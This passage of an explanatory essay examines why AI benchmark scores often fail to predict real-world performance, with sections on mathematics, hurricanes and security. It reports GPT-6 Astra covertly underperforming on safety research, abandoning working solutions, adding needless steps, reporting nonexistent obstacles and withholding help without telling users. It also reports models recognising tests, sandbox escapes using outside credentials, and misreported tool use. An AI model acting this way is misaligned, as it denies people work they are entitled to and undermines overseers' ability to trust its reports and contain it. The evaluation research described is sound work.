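The 50 copies scored nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the pixelated-picture scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting how well it handled distortion.

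Still, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated pictures, and changing the seed would not have prevented this for any of them. Underspecification explains the differences between the copies but not the drop they shared.

In another of the experiments, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested how much each version relied on gender, using sentences about people in various professions where other clues settled the answer. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions, and accuracy on the ordinary test hardly predicted that correlation.

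These models are small and old by current standards. A buyer who tests a finished model will use that same model, so the other models that training might have produced no longer matter. The risk returns when the developer replaces the model with a retrained version, which may behave differently outside the test even if it gets the same 99%.

### The system around the model

The same model can do better or worse when the software around it, called the harness, changes. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI considers one standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best models can do.

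The choice of prompt mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, a test with a simple format of 198 multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and settings, but with so few questions these differences weren't statistically significant.

The company hosting the model made a much larger difference. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open model and sell access to it, so Epoch AI gave the same models the same GPQA Diamond questions through different providers. GLM-4.6, another open Chinese model, scored around 80% through the best providers and under 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

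The model scored lower because some providers rejected requests due to traffic limits and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. A score under 40% therefore fairly describes the service but understates the accuracy of the answers that arrived intact. Customers would notice an empty reply, but other faults are easier to miss. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason wasn't passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

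These differences arose with released models, not with versions that a company had picked for a leaderboard. Safeguards can create another difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked some requests. In Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score that included refusals and substitute answers.

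Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist with access only to Fable therefore can't rely on a research score that Mythos achieved.

### The same work under another description

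In November 2026 OpenAI reported that the wording around a task could change how much of it GPT-6 Astra completed. Employees had noticed that on safety research the model abandoned working solutions, added needless preliminary steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after the researcher switched to a different model.

Safety research might have been harder, so OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to rule this out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the tasks in each pair had the same technical content and differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version read as safety research and the other as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. OpenAI's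 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals explain little of this gap. It was still 5 points when OpenAI left them out, and 4.7 points when OpenAI also removed attempts in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but doesn't prove that they caused it, because the attempts with doubts may also have differed in other ways.

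OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, and the researchers found no sign that it was hiding its abilities or working strategically against safety research, though they can't rule out motives that its written reasoning didn't reveal. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's report, also quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who objects that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

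Whatever the motive, the same technical work scored more than a third lower under a different description, so a coding test that uses only one description can overestimate performance under another. OpenAI also looked at employees' everyday use of Astra and found that the model's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, since most of the gap in the paired tasks remained when OpenAI removed attempts with such a decision.

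### When a model recognizes a test

A task's wording can also reveal that it is a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 produced text expressing suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. If it takes a fraction q of situations for tests, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

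R = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time when it thinks it is in real use. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 1.9% of the time. If it mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, users will see it misbehave nearly 10% of the time. Recognizing tests doesn't affect the results if the two rates are equal, but evaluators have trouble finding out whether they are. The more tests the model recognizes, the fewer cases remain for measuring how it behaves when it doesn't recognize one, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

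Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a model contained. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a big improvement in the test, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much of it depends on the model suspecting that it was being tested.

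Anthropic's researchers have tried to measure that dependence in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the model showed signs of recognizing a test about 13% of the time. The researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to this recognition. The model then said much less often that it suspected a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement over them.

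Anthropic suspects that noticing a test made Sonnet 4.5's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning. It doesn't think the model was trying to fool anyone, but this effect would still make the test results too favourable.

The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI found that o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about the circumstances of a task during capabilities training. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests of GPT-6 Astra less informative for this reason. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

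### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can make a test more like real use by building it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

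These conversations look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py were obvious signs of a test.

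Recognizing a test when asked is different from bringing it up unprompted. In tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned about being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers didn't detect this reasoning in capability tests, and a model that recognizes an arithmetic question as an exam can't do much more than answer it correctly anyway. In the simulated conversations, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations.

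The researchers compared their forecasts with results from OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table shows this comparison for hateful content.

| Model | Bad replies to Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | not applicable | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 20.2 | 38.0 |
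| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |

For GPT-5, the rate on the difficult prompts was about a thousand times the rate in real use. This gap is not a flaw in the test, since the prompts were chosen to cause trouble. It is more worrying that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate on the difficult prompts halved while the rate in real use more than tripled, though some of that rise may have come from changes in what users asked for. The simulation's forecasts were all within a factor of two of the real rate.

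In the safety test, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremist content. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Failures were always rare, but the test couldn't show the increase because every model had a perfect score.

Across the kinds of content that the difficult prompts covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were the extremism results, where they predicted no change. Without those three, the gap narrows to nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for the prompts.

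A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much, so Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in most of the others. So far, the simulation looks more useful for warning of large changes than as a general improvement on the previous model's rates.

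Its predictions across 60 combinations of category and model had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale. Even a rough forecast would put most kinds of misbehaviour in the right order, though, because some are hundreds of times as common as others.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Although the test used real conversations, the researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, rather than to changes in users' conversations. If the systems had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

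The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting how often it would occur. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. But this is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many rarer faults the search would miss.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve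 no tools, so these faults have few chances to appear.

Agents are also harder to simulate because their actions change things. Letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of past tool use. When a judging model compared real and simulated work by coding agents, it picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

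The digital bank Nubank takes a simpler approach with its customer-service agents. Before release, it tests them in simulated conversations in which any tool that could change a customer's records returns an invented response. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. The simulations don't test the bank's own systems, including delays and lasting effects on accounts, so Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with live customers.

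All these methods can miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. New abilities can also cause failures that old conversations would never trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When a limited group of employees used it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before letting a limited group use it again.

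## Where have high scores carried over to real results?

OpenAI's tests missed faults that appeared once its employees gave a model long tasks. But in mathematics, good test scores meant more for research than many people expected. AI went on to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### From school problems to open ones

Five years ago, every AI system struggled with simple school word problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). By 2025 the best models had similar scores near the top of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That July, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had won gold. FrontierMath's problems are much harder, but Claude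 Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in 2026.

All these tests use problems with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says this is why the olympiad results didn't necessarily mean that AI would make important advances in research. As late as 28 August 2026, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though they granted that AI was producing stunning results.

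Later results have answered these doubts, at least about solving problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an unusual approach he and a colleague had developed, and that OpenAI denied any access to their work. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites a BBC report that many mathematicians were sceptical of the announcement, and that researchers don't yet have as much confidence in OpenAI's proof as in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.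 On 6 October OpenAI published results on another 372 open problems, in fields from algebra to logic.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI wasn't mainly finding counterexamples.

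Ranking problems by mentions makes the count hard to inflate with easy ones, though it isn't the same as ranking them by importance. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, many of these problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from famous questions. Lists of open problems can also be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's conjectures went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

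### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A formula predicts how many primes there are below any number x, and its error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs that make the function equal zero. If no zero has a real part above β, the error is at most roughly x^β. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter have a real part of ½, so the error is at most roughly x^½.

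For more than 160 years nobody could prove that β had any fixed upper limit below 1. Then OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that β is at most 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and gave Anthropic's model Claude most of the credit. When estimating the number of primes below 10¹⁶, the October result limits the error to roughly 10¹⁴, and the November result limits it to roughly 10⁸.

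Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Anyone could run the check, which took hours. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared full confidence in the result, as Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

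### What the test scores predicted

The doubters were wrong about where AI was heading, but they had a point about what an olympiad medal proved. Later models, most of them unreleased at the time, produced the major results of 2026. Once every leading model had a gold medal, nobody could use the medal to predict which of them would solve an open problem.

The success rate on open problems was also far lower than on tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a separate set of unsolved problems whose proposed solutions a program can check. According to a comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 by early August, mostly the less interesting ones. For its October results, OpenAI's model tried 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of the 372 published problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000.

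Solving 6% of problems that had defeated human experts is impressive, but it is far below the model's near-perfect contest scores. As with the rebuilt image tests described earlier, improvements in benchmark scores carried over much better than the scores themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what kinds of problem the model fails on, because the company hasn't released that data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

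Released models help with ordinary research too. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in a day routine work that would previously have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had already spent considerable time on two problems when he saw GPT-5.6 Pro solve each of them on the first attempt. Saha's estimate may be off, since METR's programmers misjudged how much time AI saved them, but Gowers's evidence is two solved problems rather than an estimate of time saved.

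### Is a solved problem also a proxy?

In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing through famous problems will produce many true-or-false verdicts and leave out the rest of this process.

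The argument has the same form as the warning from the heart-drug trial described earlier. Solving problems used to come with understanding because people had to understand a problem to solve it, but that may not hold when a machine produces the solution.

So far the evidence is mixed. A week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, which is what the medallists want from a solution. But Globes reports that James Maynard, who signed the declaration, told the BBC he thinks nobody fully understands the Riemann proof yet. OpenAI made its October results harder to learn from by publishing summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

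In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI's proofs mean, as they did with that one.

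That may well happen, but it took decades for the finite simple groups, and AI now produces hundreds of papers at once. The medallists' objection means that the count of 32 is a poor measure of how much mathematicians have learned, but there is still evidence that progress on tests carried over to solving open problems.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts are easier to judge because the storm's path is known within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model did well on past storms and then in live use. AFP reported in November 2026, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives towns an extra day to decide whether to evacuate.

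The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that in the 2026 season the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

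Lowry's figures stop at 6 September, with almost half the Atlantic season still to come. "Up to 30%" is the model's largest lead, not its average one. A few months also include only a small number of storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers to test questions about a single passage. The evidence would be stronger after several full seasons.

The error in a storm's predicted path is also not the outcome that people on the coast care about. An error of 50 kilometres may do no harm over open sea, but near a city it could send the wrong neighbourhoods to shelters. Better path predictions should still help, but only if someone issues a warning and people act on it.

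### Software flaws found and fixed

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions were generous, with no active defenders on the network, the models' safeguards off, and a setup error that gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

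By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in real software, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports crediting AI make up most of the extra disclosures in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source projects. They make up only a small share of the rise for Firefox, Microsoft and the databases that cover all software. People don't have to mention that they used AI, so these credits probably understate its role. Disclosures of more severe flaws generally grew more slowly.

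Scores rose at the same time as discoveries of real flaws surged, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. Also, breaking into a network and finding new flaws are different skills. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had beaten the small network in April. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

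Finding a flaw makes software safer only if someone fixes it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been recent, and the real share could be higher if maintainers had fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open.

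A company with a large security staff can fix flaws faster than the many open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

### What the successes have in common

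Some scores may carry over because the test applies the same standard as the real work, because its conditions are close to real use, or because the result depends little on other people. The table gives rough judgements of how well each explanation fits the cases so far.

| From the test to the real result | Same standard? | Similar conditions? | Depends on other people? | Did success carry over? |
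|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems to open problems | Partly | No | Little | Yes, at a much lower rate |
| Past storms to live storms | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Simulated networks to finding real flaws | Partly | Partly | Little | Probably |
| Simulated networks to fixed flaws | No | No | A lot | Little so far |
| Coding tests to merged patches | No | Partly | A lot | Partly |
| Medical questions to patients' choices | No | No | A lot | No |

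Dependence on other people is the best-supported explanation, because security lets us compare work with and without it in one field. AI quickly found the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, but progress slowed when maintainers had to act. Similarly, in coding, the amount of code grew much faster than the number of finished releases. But working through a person doesn't always spoil the result. In the biology study described earlier, models helped novices a great deal with computer-based problems.

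In mathematics, high scores have carried over to real results even though the tests differ from research. Olympiad problems have known answers and take hours, while open problems may have no solution that anyone can reach. It seems to have helped that mathematicians can check the finished work. If a model succeeds with probability w on each attempt, someone has to check an average of 1/w attempts for each success. At a 6% success rate, that is about 17 attempts, so if an expert needs a week for each check, a single theorem takes about 17 weeks of work. If a computer can do the checking, the failures use little more than computing time. A law office couldn't use a system that got 6% of its deadlines right, because it has no easy way to tell which ones are right.

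The checker has limits, too. When Leech and colleagues wrote, only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had a complete Lean proof, so people had to check the others by reading them. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Lean also can't check whether someone has translated a problem correctly, and Left to Solve lists valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. This is a small worry for the October result on the zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition.

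In physics, the final check is usually an experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes AI's results in the field as mixed and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That fits the explanation, but a single failure on one of the hardest problems in science barely tests it.

For now, this explanation is a conjecture. It comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it tempting to fill in the table to match them. The fields also differ in how much money companies have spent on them. According to estimates in the BBC report, AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing to solve the great mathematical problems. Work that a program can check attracts such spending because developers can train a model on millions of attempts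 without paying anyone to mark them. Mathematics might therefore have come out ahead because of how developers trained the models, whatever the tests were like. A fairer trial would use the table's three questions to predict which scores will carry over in fields where nobody has yet measured real results, and then collect those results.
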